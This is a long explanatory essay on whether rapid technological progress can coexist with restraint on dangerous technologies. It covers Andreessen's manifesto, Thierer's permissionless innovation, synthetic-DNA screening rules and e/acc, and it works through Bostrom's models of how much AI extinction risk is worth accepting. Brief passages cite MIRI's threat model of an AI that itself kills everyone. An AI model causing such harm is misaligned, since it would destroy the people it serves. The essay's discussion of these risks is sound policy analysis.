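# Unrestrained technological progress and the regulation of powerful technologies: are they compatible?

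## What the question means

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and deserves encouragement. Most of its critics accept that technology has made people richer and healthier, but they argue that a few technologies are dangerous enough to need limits, and that competing companies and countries will not adopt those limits on their own. Whether fast progress and collective limits can coexist is an old question in economics and political philosophy, and artificial intelligence has made it urgent.

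In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the optimists' best-known text, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths are a form of murder if a withheld AI could have prevented them. Fortune (2023) replied by questioning whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine and asking about the lives that AI might end. Three years later, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the idea within nine hours.

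Andreessen and Amodei both want technology to save lives. Amodei's essay opens with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and it mentions a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The two disagree about whether faster progress saves more lives than it puts at risk.

### Terms

Technological progress is growth in what people can do with the means they have. Economists usually measure it as productivity growth, meaning more output from the same inputs, as does Andreessen. This definition doesn't depend on whether a technology is harmful, so a cheaper way of making nerve gas also counts as progress. Reserving the word "progress" for changes that leave people better off would exclude dangerous inventions by definition, leaving nothing to debate.

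A technology is powerful if its effects are large, spread fast or are hard to reverse. The effects can be good or bad, so vaccines and nuclear weapons both qualify. Irreversibility is especially important because people learn to live with most inventions by trial and error, which works only if they can survive their errors and correct them.

Regulation means binding rules that an authority makes and can enforce with penalties. Coordination means agreement among parties who could benefit from breaking it. The two often go together, but either can exist alone. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its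 terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police, with only a vague reference to later laws. The accord is coordination without regulation, because a signatory that walks away risks its reputation but not a fine. A country that licenses a technology without any international agreement has regulation without coordination. Sometimes coordination needs regulation to get started. Amodei points out that some agreements between rival AI companies would be legally difficult and would require government support.

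Much governance in practice falls between these two. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who has defended the freedom to innovate for decades, uses the term "soft law" for industry codes of conduct, negotiated best practices and similar informal arrangements. In *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything*, Thierer (2017) argued that soft law was already the main way the United States governed new technology, including driverless cars, drones and AI. He conceded that people on all sides doubt whether it can be enforced.

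Two ideas from economics explain why anyone would want rules when developers already have their own reasons to avoid disasters. An external cost is harm from an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. A factory owner who weighs only the price of a filter against the firm's profit ignores the harm to the neighbours' health, so the factory pollutes more than it would if the owner had to pay for the damage. Benefits can also go to people other than the decision-maker. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, and the other 98% goes to society. (Part of that 98% goes to paying customers, so not all of it is external in the strict sense, but the inventor has no reason to count it either way.) On this evidence, markets left alone produce too little innovation. But the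 figure measures the value created, not the harm to outsiders, so the arguments from external benefits and external costs can both be sound, even about the same invention.

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from enjoying. National defence is the textbook example, and a lower chance of a pandemic is another. Because people benefit whether or not they contribute, each has a reason to let others pay, and too little of the good gets made. Andreessen lists basic research and national defence among the things that market wealth pays for. He is right, but it pays for them largely through taxes, which are binding rules.

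### Three theses about restraint

"Technology should be free" can mean at least three things, and they differ in how many rules they exclude.

*No restraint* is the thesis that no technology should be slowed by rules or agreements made before harm occurs, whether these are laws or pacts between companies. Courts could still punish fraud or award damages afterwards. Andreessen comes close to this position in his manifesto, where he objects to "any" slowing of AI and lists the precautionary principle (the rule that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it) as an enemy. Because the thesis covers every technology, a single one that was worth slowing in advance would refute it.

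*Innovation by default* is the more modest and far more widely held view that a technology should be free unless serious harm has been shown. Thierer (2014) gives the fullest defence of it in *Permissionless Innovation*. He starts from what he calls "the permission question", whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. He answers that they generally should not have to, and that whoever wants a restriction bears the burden of proof. In the 2017 essay he bases this on five claims: innovation matters more than anything else to long-term well-being; societies learn by trying things and adapting; restrictions should be a last resort; policy should respond to evidence of concrete harm; and flexible remedies after the fact usually work better than rigid controls beforehand. He also observes that people who take this view hardly ever ask for the abolition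 of any existing law or agency, and he thinks most of them mean something like "don't rush to regulate".

*Selective restraint* holds that most technology should move fast while governments or developers slow or control a few dangerous kinds. Its supporters need not favor regulation in general any more than Thierer does. They may want fewer rules for drones, houses and medical devices but strict ones for a few exceptions. Amodei has become an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation to limit its speed.

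Innovation by default and selective restraint are closer to each other than either is to no restraint, because both allow exceptions. They differ over how much evidence an exception needs and who has to produce it, which becomes clear only when one applies them to specific cases.

### An app and a pathogen maker

Suppose a programmer finishes a carpooling app. Under all three theses, the programmer should release it. If the app cheats its users, they can delete it, the app store can remove it and a court can order compensation. The damage would be limited and mostly reversible, so a supporter of selective restraint has no more reason than Andreessen to demand a licence.

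Requiring permission here would also mean losing benefits that are easy to overlook. Thierer's main example is the internet. Commercial use was prohibited until 1989, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, was antisocial and illegal. Online shops, search engines and social networks followed once the network opened to business. Nobody in 1982 could have listed what the ban was preventing, because those things did not exist yet. Economists call such forgone benefits opportunity costs. They give innovation by default much of its appeal, since people harmed by a bad product can complain, but people who would have gained from a product that was never made don't know who they are.

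Suppose that someone invents a machine, about as expensive as a laptop, with which a person of modest training could make a dangerous virus. The machine is imaginary, but laboratories that once ordered most of their synthetic DNA from specialist companies can now make sequences in-house with benchtop synthesisers. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the American standards agency, describes the technology as both fundamental to the country's biotechnology and open to deliberate misuse. That combination makes the case hard, because a tool with no good uses would be simple to ban.

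Under a policy of no restraint, the seller could go ahead, and whoever released a virus would be punished. But punishment does little to deter someone who does not fear it, and no culprit could pay for a pandemic, so almost all of the cost would fall on other people. Under selective restraint, regulators would control the machine before the first sale, even though it has not yet hurt anybody, and would leave the rest of biotechnology alone.

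It is unclear what innovation by default implies, because Thierer, its leading advocate, has stated the test in different ways. His 2014 book requires "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm" before any preventive restriction. By that standard, the machine could be sold until someone had used it to cause harm. His 2017 essay requires evidence of "concrete potential harm", which a laboratory demonstration could supply. Thierer also accepts, in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, that precaution has better grounds where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". A pandemic from a homemade virus would be irreversible and catastrophic, but it is much less clear that one is highly probable in any given year. A reader who insists on every item in the list could therefore still conclude that the machine should be sold, while one who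 gives more weight to the last two would side with selective restraint. The choice between the two theses thus depends largely on how to treat harms that are unlikely but enormous.

Restraint can also fall well short of a ban, as US policy on synthetic DNA shows. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a rule requiring researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening had previously been voluntary. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the change because it makes misuse harder. But he noted that it covers only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so a determined attacker could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them. The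 rule also does not cover privately funded buyers or machines already in use. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urges Congress to extend the system to the rest of the market. If "unrestrained" is taken strictly, it excludes even this limited rule, which stops no legitimate experiment and mainly adds a check at the point of sale.

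### Three senses of "compatible"

If "unrestrained" progress means progress under the no-restraint thesis, it is incompatible by definition with binding rules made in advance. Innovation by default and selective restraint are, also by definition, compatible with some such rules, because both provide for them. These answers are trivial, and nobody can learn from them how a law would affect medicine, wages or safety. Still, the definitional point harms public debate, where people infer from "this rule restrains a technology" that "this rule is against progress".

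The more interesting question is whether, *in practice*, progress as a whole can stay fast while a few technologies are restrained. This depends on two conditions, either of which can fail without the other. The restraint has to hold, which it will not if competitors ignore it or move abroad. It also has to stay narrow, without spreading to harmless technologies or protecting established firms from newcomers.

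It also matters which few technologies are regulated. Thierer calls AI "the most important general-purpose technology of modern times". A general-purpose technology, like electricity, has uses in most industries, so slowing it could slow many other things at once. A limit on virus-making machines carries much less of that risk.

"Fast" also depends on what progress is compared with. Amodei promises that under a slower pace "progress will still seem fast", which most naturally means fast by past standards. Andreessen, in his claim about lost lives, compares a slowed world with the one that would have existed without the slowdown. Both could be right, because AI might improve faster than any earlier technology and still arrive a year too late for some patients. Anyone judging whether restraint is compatible with progress in practice therefore has to say how much delay would count as a failure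 and weigh that delay against the harm it might prevent.

The last sense is *mutual need*, in which progress may depend on certain rules and rules on progress. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne made part of this point in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (2014), which complains that people were stretching Thierer's slogan. He distinguishes being free to innovate without government permission from being free to ignore private agreements. An inventor who needs no licence from the state may still need the consent of the people whose property the invention uses, and property and contract are systems of binding rules. Liability law and safety standards can also help progress by giving customers grounds to trust a product they cannot test. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the signing of the White House accord that "safety is how trust is earned".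 Two weeks earlier, he had argued against slowing AI and advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to a *Guardian* report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The two statements are consistent if safety measures help make fast progress possible.

Companies sometimes ask for rules. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists industry support for mandatory screening among the reasons US policy on synthetic DNA gained momentum. But she also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms gain control of the regulator or the content of its rules.

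Regulation can also depend on progress, though this is less obvious. Screening DNA orders takes software that can recognise a dangerous sequence, and somebody had to develop it. Amodei argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced systems go wrong. If that is correct, some progress had to come before restraint could be useful.

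Progress needs some rules, but that does not show that it needs any particular one. A person can believe firmly in property, contract and liability while rejecting every licence for AI models or DNA synthesisers. Andreessen already takes property, contract and liability for granted when he praises markets, and the dispute is over licensing.

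## The case for progress without restraint

The usual source for the case against all restraint is Andreessen's manifesto, which does not look much like an argument. Most of its paragraphs begin with "We believe", and a list of "patron saints" takes the place of endnotes. Readers who like Andreessen's text answer complaints about this by pointing out that a manifesto exists to declare beliefs. But the beliefs fit together, and in order they make a fairly tight case:

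1. Human welfare grows chiefly because technology improves.
2. Markets find and spread useful technology better than planners do.
3. When a technology does harm, later technology repairs it.
4. Delaying a technology kills people whom it would have saved.
5. Restraint is therefore wrong.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical claims, and serious evidence supports each of them. The conclusion is a moral judgement about every technology, so it follows only if the premises hold without important exceptions.

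### Growth and longer lives

Andreessen argues for premise 1 by elimination. He writes that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going forever. He adds that "everything good is downstream of growth".

His list leaves out machinery, buildings and education, but research on economic growth mostly supports him. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow estimated that extra capital explained about an eighth of the rise in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. He attributed the rest to technical change, though that remainder also includes better schooling, better management and anything else he did not measure. Health has improved greatly too, with average life expectancy worldwide rising from around 30 years in 1800 to above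 70 today.

Technology probably accounts for more of those extra years than growth does. The demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes and life expectancies in the 1930s and the 1960s, and found in 1975 that rising income accounted for only 10 to 25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy. People in the 1960s lived much longer than people with the same income had lived a generation earlier, largely because of better medicine and public health. This supports Andreessen's view of technology but undercuts his claim that everything good comes from growth. Much of the improvement came through city waterworks and vaccination campaigns, and governments ran many of them.

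Premise 1 is therefore a good description of technology as a whole, but some technologies can be terrible even if the average is excellent. The law article *Antisocial Innovation* gives cigarette additives and firearm bump stocks as examples of inventions that are simply bad for society.

### What markets know

For premise 2, Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no one person has all the knowledge an economy depends on. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and thousands of firms start to use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. A planner would have to collect all that information first. With new technology a planner is even worse off, because nobody knows in advance which inventions will work or what customers will do with them, and letting many firms try, and most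 of them fail, is a way to find out.

This is a strong argument against planning, but a rule against a particular hazard requires far less knowledge. An official who bans lead in paint does not need to know how many houses people want to paint, or in what colour. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that banning certain poisonous substances, or requiring precautions in their use, is fully compatible with competition.

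Prices also leave out effects that nobody pays for. The price of tin, for example, doesn't reflect how a smelter affects people who drink from the river below it. Andreessen's claim that in a market "both sides benefit from the exchange or it doesn't happen" may be true of the buyer and the seller, but it doesn't cover these other people.

His own examples of technology solving problems are also mixed. The US Defense Department paid for the forerunner of the internet, and foundations and governments funded the breeding work behind the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops in poor countries. He also praises President Nixon's call for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000, which was about as close to a central plan as American energy policy has come. Prewitt (2025) goes much further in *The Progress Paradox*, arguing that when either markets or technology develops, the other tends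 to stagnate. The examples support a more modest claim, that markets have had a lot of help with the early, unprofitable stages of invention.

### Where the 2% comes from

Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. He inferred this from figures for the whole American economy outside farming, over roughly the second half of the twentieth century, rather than from measurements of individual inventions. When a new technology makes production cheaper, the saving goes either to customers as lower prices or to firms as extra profit. If innovators kept most of the saving, profits would rise strongly with productivity and prices would fall relatively little.

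*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by NBER, the American economic research organisation that published his paper, gives the two figures behind the result. An innovator keeps about 7% of the gain in the first year. The extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy the idea, while society continues to benefit.

An innovator who captures 7% of an invention's value in the first year can end up with only about 2% of its total value. Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society forever, and the innovator makes $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. If future money is worth 9% less for each year of waiting (a rate that reproduces Nordhaus's result), the innovator's income is worth about $24 today and society's gain about $1,100, which makes the innovator's share 2.2%.

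This is an average across very different industries. Drug companies, with their strong patents, may keep a large part of the value they create, while a better method of weather forecasting earns its inventor almost nothing. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, repeated the estimate for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the value.

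Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". But if markets alone produce too little innovation, someone else has to pay for more of it. *R&D is a huge externality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments recover much more than 2% because they tax the whole economy that benefits. The best evidence that innovators are generous therefore also supports public research funding, which fits awkwardly with premise 2.

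The figure also leaves out harm. According to *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, patents give inventors a meaningful share of the benefits of their inventions while largely insulating them from the damage. Whether inventors build the right things depends on how their share of the benefits compares with their share of the harm. Suppose an invention brings its users $100 billion in benefits but does $150 billion of harm to everyone else, so that society would be better off without it. An inventor who keeps 2% of the benefits earns $2 billion. If courts make the inventor pay for 1% of the harm, or $1.5 billion, the project is still profitable. At 2%, the bill is $3 billion and the project stops. An inventor who keeps only a small share of the benefits can therefore still profit from a harmful invention if their share of the harm is even smaller.

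### Repair, and failures that allow only one try

Andreessen states premise 3 without qualification when he writes that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". His examples are the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, heating for cold, air conditioning for heat, the internet for isolation and vaccines for disease. Almost all of these problems are older than the technology that might be blamed for them. The examples therefore show that technology overcomes natural hardship, but they are little evidence that it can solve the problems it creates.

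Refrigerants are a better example because later technology did repair the damage from earlier technology, twice. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace toxic gases that had poisoned people in their homes. In 1974 two scientists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer. Industry developed substitutes, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But it took a treaty, signed in 1987, to make everyone switch, and the damage had built up slowly enough that people had decades to notice it.

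Andreessen's evidence on the climate is weaker. He writes that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were 100 years ago. But the country's population has roughly tripled since then, so its total emissions, which drive warming, are much higher.

The best theoretical support for premise 3 comes from the physicist David Deutsch, whom the manifesto quotes on the duty to be optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people can bring about any change the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge. Problems never run out, but each one can be solved. Deutsch also has a good answer to anyone who thinks that standing still is safe. He argues that the past civilisations that failed were poor, with feeble technology and mistaken ideas about the world, and that more caution would not have saved them because they lacked innovation. A defender of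 Andreessen quotes this passage against the precautionary principle.

However, Deutsch's principle is about what is possible, and doesn't cover how long it will take. People can repair damage only if some of them survive and they act before the damage is complete. Critics of fast AI development think that neither is guaranteed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, holds that human extinction is the most likely outcome if anyone soon builds an AI far more capable than humans with anything like current methods. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued for years that people would have to make such a system safe on the first critical try. Unlike a rocket explosion, a failure that killed everyone would leave no engineers to learn from it.

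MIRI's forecast is contested, but the logical point does not depend on it. Premise 3 generalises from harms that people survived, so its examples could not include a harm that killed everyone, however likely such harms might be in future.

Optimists can reply that nature also allows only one try, since an asteroid could end civilisation before anyone had built the means to deflect it. That is true, but the risk from nature is very low. The manifesto opens with the remark that our species is 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about one in twelve trillion. The natural risk must therefore be far lower than 1%, although this estimate is rough because only a species that survived could make it. A technology that added even a 1% risk of extinction per century would be much more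 dangerous than nature has been.

### The deaths that delay causes

The best evidence for Premise 4 comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires proof that a drug is safe and effective before anyone can sell it, and for decades many drugs reached European patients years before they reached Americans. The policy analyst Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that such delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths per decade, while the FDA saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives by being stricter than foreign regulators. The first range is wide because the estimate is very uncertain, but there is a convincing reason to expect some bias towards delay. Officials who approve a dangerous drug will see its victims in the newspapers, but they face less pressure over people who die waiting for a good drug, because most of those people don't know it existed.

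The thalidomide disaster is evidence for the other side. European doctors prescribed the drug for morning sickness from the late 1950s, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better evidence. Whether her delay saved lives or led to more deaths depended on the drug, so nobody could have judged it by its length alone.

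The same is true of premise 4 in general. Delay causes more deaths than it prevents only if the technology turns out to be safe on balance, which is usually what people dispute about a new technology. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, states the optimists' worry more carefully than Andreessen does. It says that delaying human-level AI "may postpone medical breakthroughs" and so shorten the lives of people alive today, and that supporters of delay tend to treat this harm as negligible next to extinction. The complaint is fair, because anyone who wants to slow a promising technology should estimate how many people will die in the meantime.

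An argument for going ahead with a technology has to weigh the benefits lost by waiting against the risks of proceeding. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi as a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse, even though the five minutes are a real benefit. The example does not settle the question for AI, where the benefit is much larger and might include cures for fatal diseases.

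Andreessen's accusation of "murder" rests on a further premise about responsibility. If an official knowingly blocks a cure that works, the accusation has some force, although most people would still say the disease killed the patient. If nobody yet knows whether the technology will cure patients or harm them, both the official who blocks it and the developer who goes ahead are deciding under uncertainty.

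### What is left of the argument

All four premises hold for most technologies, but they would have to hold for all technologies to justify restraining none.

The premises do support innovation by default. Delay harms people who cannot complain, officials know less than people in the market do about what an invention could become, and people can usually repair the damage if an invention turns out badly. These are good reasons to put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. Noah Smith, an economics writer who calls himself a techno-optimist with reservations, similarly argues in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* that technology usually makes life better for most people, though not always. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied to the manifesto in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed.

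The four premises no longer favor innovation by default over selective restraint when a technology's failure would be irreversible. Past repairs are not evidence that such a failure could be repaired, and the lives lost to delay must be weighed against the lives the technology puts at risk.

### An argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Andreessen names its pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord, among his patron saints. He also says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". But unlike his, the founders' main argument does not depend on saving lives.

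Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the tendency of matter to rearrange itself so that it takes in energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe strongly favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too dispersed to use). Living things do this, and do more of it by reproducing, while intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. Jezos and bayeslord describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete for the same resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the companies and states most useful to civilisation. They conclude that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" and help this process along.

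The conclusion would not follow even if every step of the physics were right. A tendency in nature is a fact about what happens, and what ought to happen cannot be derived from such a fact without a further premise about what is good. David Hume made this general point in the eighteenth century. A reader's comment under the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrates it with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

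The physics also doesn't favour civilisation over other processes that produce entropy. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the living forest did, and so would a nuclear war. Thermodynamics determines which way a process can run but not how fast, so it offers no reason to hurry. A movement to promote intelligence would also be unnecessary if the universe really did guarantee more of it.

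A second argument in the notes relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher rather than on thermodynamics. The theorem states that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Jezos and bayeslord apply this to firms and societies. They argue that regulation makes them more alike and so slows their adaptation, and that regulators' simple models cannot keep up with a chaotic economy. This is close to Hayek's argument and has much of the same force, but it has the same gap as premise 3. Selection improves a population because the failures die out and the rest carry on, so it cannot work if the only civilisation there is fails.

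The movement and its most famous supporter may not want the same future. Andreessen insists that the union of technology and markets "works for us". Jezos and bayeslord claim "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into machines so that it can spread to the stars. If machines replaced people, that would contradict Andreessen's promise, but it would not obviously count as a failure by the standard in Jezos and bayeslord's notes.

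### Little Tech

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, a less sweeping policy version of the manifesto, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) speak for their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They call bad government policies the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups as opposed to the giants of Big Tech. They promise to support politicians of either party who back startups, oppose those who are against startups, and work with those who are sympathetic but have concerns.

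Proponents' central argument is about regulatory capture, in which a company begins small, becomes dominant and then lobbies for rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. They argue that a rule officials write for safety can therefore end up protecting a monopoly. For example, a requirement that costs $5 million a year to follow is negligible for a trillion-dollar company but would bankrupt a startup of ten people.

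Andreessen and Horowitz note, as evidence of decline, that productivity growth is lower today than before the 1970s, despite the computer and the internet. They blame a cycle in which big companies use government against startups. But software has been one of the most lightly regulated industries in America, so slow growth could also mean that light regulation alone does not bring fast growth. Both explanations could be partly right, since average productivity growth also includes heavily regulated industries such as housing and energy.

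The agenda is friendlier to government than the manifesto. It credits American success partly to the rule of law and to long-term public investment in research. It opposes bad policy, which leaves room for good policy. Critics doubt how much the firm cares about small companies. Techdirt, a technology news site, wrote in June 2026 that the slogan had always rung hollow because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. His board seat is a reason to look closely at which rules the firm calls bad, but it does not refute the argument about compliance costs.

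*The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, published by a16z, argues that rules should cover harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. Such a law would punish someone who used a chatbot for fraud but put no limits on whoever trained the model. That seems sensible for fraud, because the harm is limited and the culprit is a person. It offers much less protection against the failure MIRI fears, in which the model itself does the damage and no later prosecution can help.

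The firm now asks for some rules. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls the choice between innovation and safety a false one and says that Congress "can and should design a federal AI framework" to protect individuals and families. In 2023 Andreessen had listed "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology. The firm's official position has thus moved from almost no restraint to roughly innovation by default. The change matters because the firm is influential. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (February 2026) reported that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly call a16z before any other outsider about moves that could affect AI companies.

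Andreessen's views seem to have changed less. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued its 2023 podcast about the manifesto. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation from June, he still names regulation, policy choices and limited infrastructure as some of the biggest barriers to progress. Heads of leading AI companies shifted more sharply in September, when they backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, that other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

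## How much risk faster progress is worth

Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how large a risk of catastrophe people should accept in return for faster progress. Most of their models concern AI, which might bring both the largest benefits and the largest losses. Their answers range from refusing a 2% chance of human extinction to accepting a 97% chance, depending on the assumptions. The models are simple enough that readers can see which assumptions cause the difference.

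### Surgery for a fatal disease

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent decades warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that even a high risk of this may be worth taking. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to dangerous surgery for a heart disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and even ageing. One can therefore calculate the deaths that Andreessen claims delay causes.

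Bostrom uses a *person-affecting* standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* standard would also count future generations, who will never exist if humanity dies out.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

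(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. At a constant death rate m, a person has 1/m years left on average. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after the launch. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) · q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

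x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, it would fall from 97.1% to 33%.

The result also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth 33 present years and the 40 years are worth 18, so the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%.

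### When to launch

Developers could also launch later. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people who might have lived for centuries die in the meantime.

A simplified example shows how to weigh the two. It treats a successful launch as a fixed prize and ignores the value of the years before it. Let P be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and let r be the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Waiting pays while

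r · P/(1 − P) > m₀

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of success from another year of safety work. The right side is the share of people who die during that year and so miss the benefits.

In this example, a year's work cuts the risk by a tenth (r = 10%), and 2.5% of people die each year (m₀ = 2.5%), which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. At a risk of 40%, a year's work reduces the risk to 36% and raises the chance of success from 60% to 64%. That is a gain of nearly 7%, well above the 2.5% of people who die. At a risk of 20%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a gain of exactly 2.5%, which only matches the deaths. The best time to launch is therefore when the risk reaches 20%, which takes about seven years if it starts at 40%. No delay is justified if the risk starts at 20%.

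Bostrom's full formula also counts the years before launch, and gives about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and just over seven years for 40%. The following delays come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without any discounting of the future:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
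| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The original table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader noticed the misprint, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.)

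Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. If safety work doesn't reduce the risk, waiting doesn't help, and if it reduces the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough.

Discounting the future usually lengthens the best delay before launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately without discounting, but to wait 29 years with a 3% discount rate. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, an immediate launch is best again. The best delay varies less if the risk falls by 10% a year. It is then 9.4 years without discounting, 11.3 years with discounting, and 6.7 years with both discounting and the better life after launch.

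Bostrom also considers people who value their tenth century of life less than their first. This adds some caution, lengthening the last of those delays to 8.4 years. Even then, the launch goes ahead with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

### A late, short pause

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once researchers can study the finished system directly. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

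In the scenario, all these pauses end exactly when progress slows. The case for a *short* pause therefore depends largely on Bostrom's guess about how soon the easy safety gains run out. The case for a *late* pause rests only on the more plausible assumption that researchers learn more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors.

Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it would be worthwhile to speed up development and then pause at the end. He says this is not a policy recommendation, because a badly designed pause could drive development to less careful countries or become permanent.

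### What extra wealth is worth

Bostrom's results depend on longer life, whereas the economist Charles Jones starts with higher consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and he asks how long we should keep using it.

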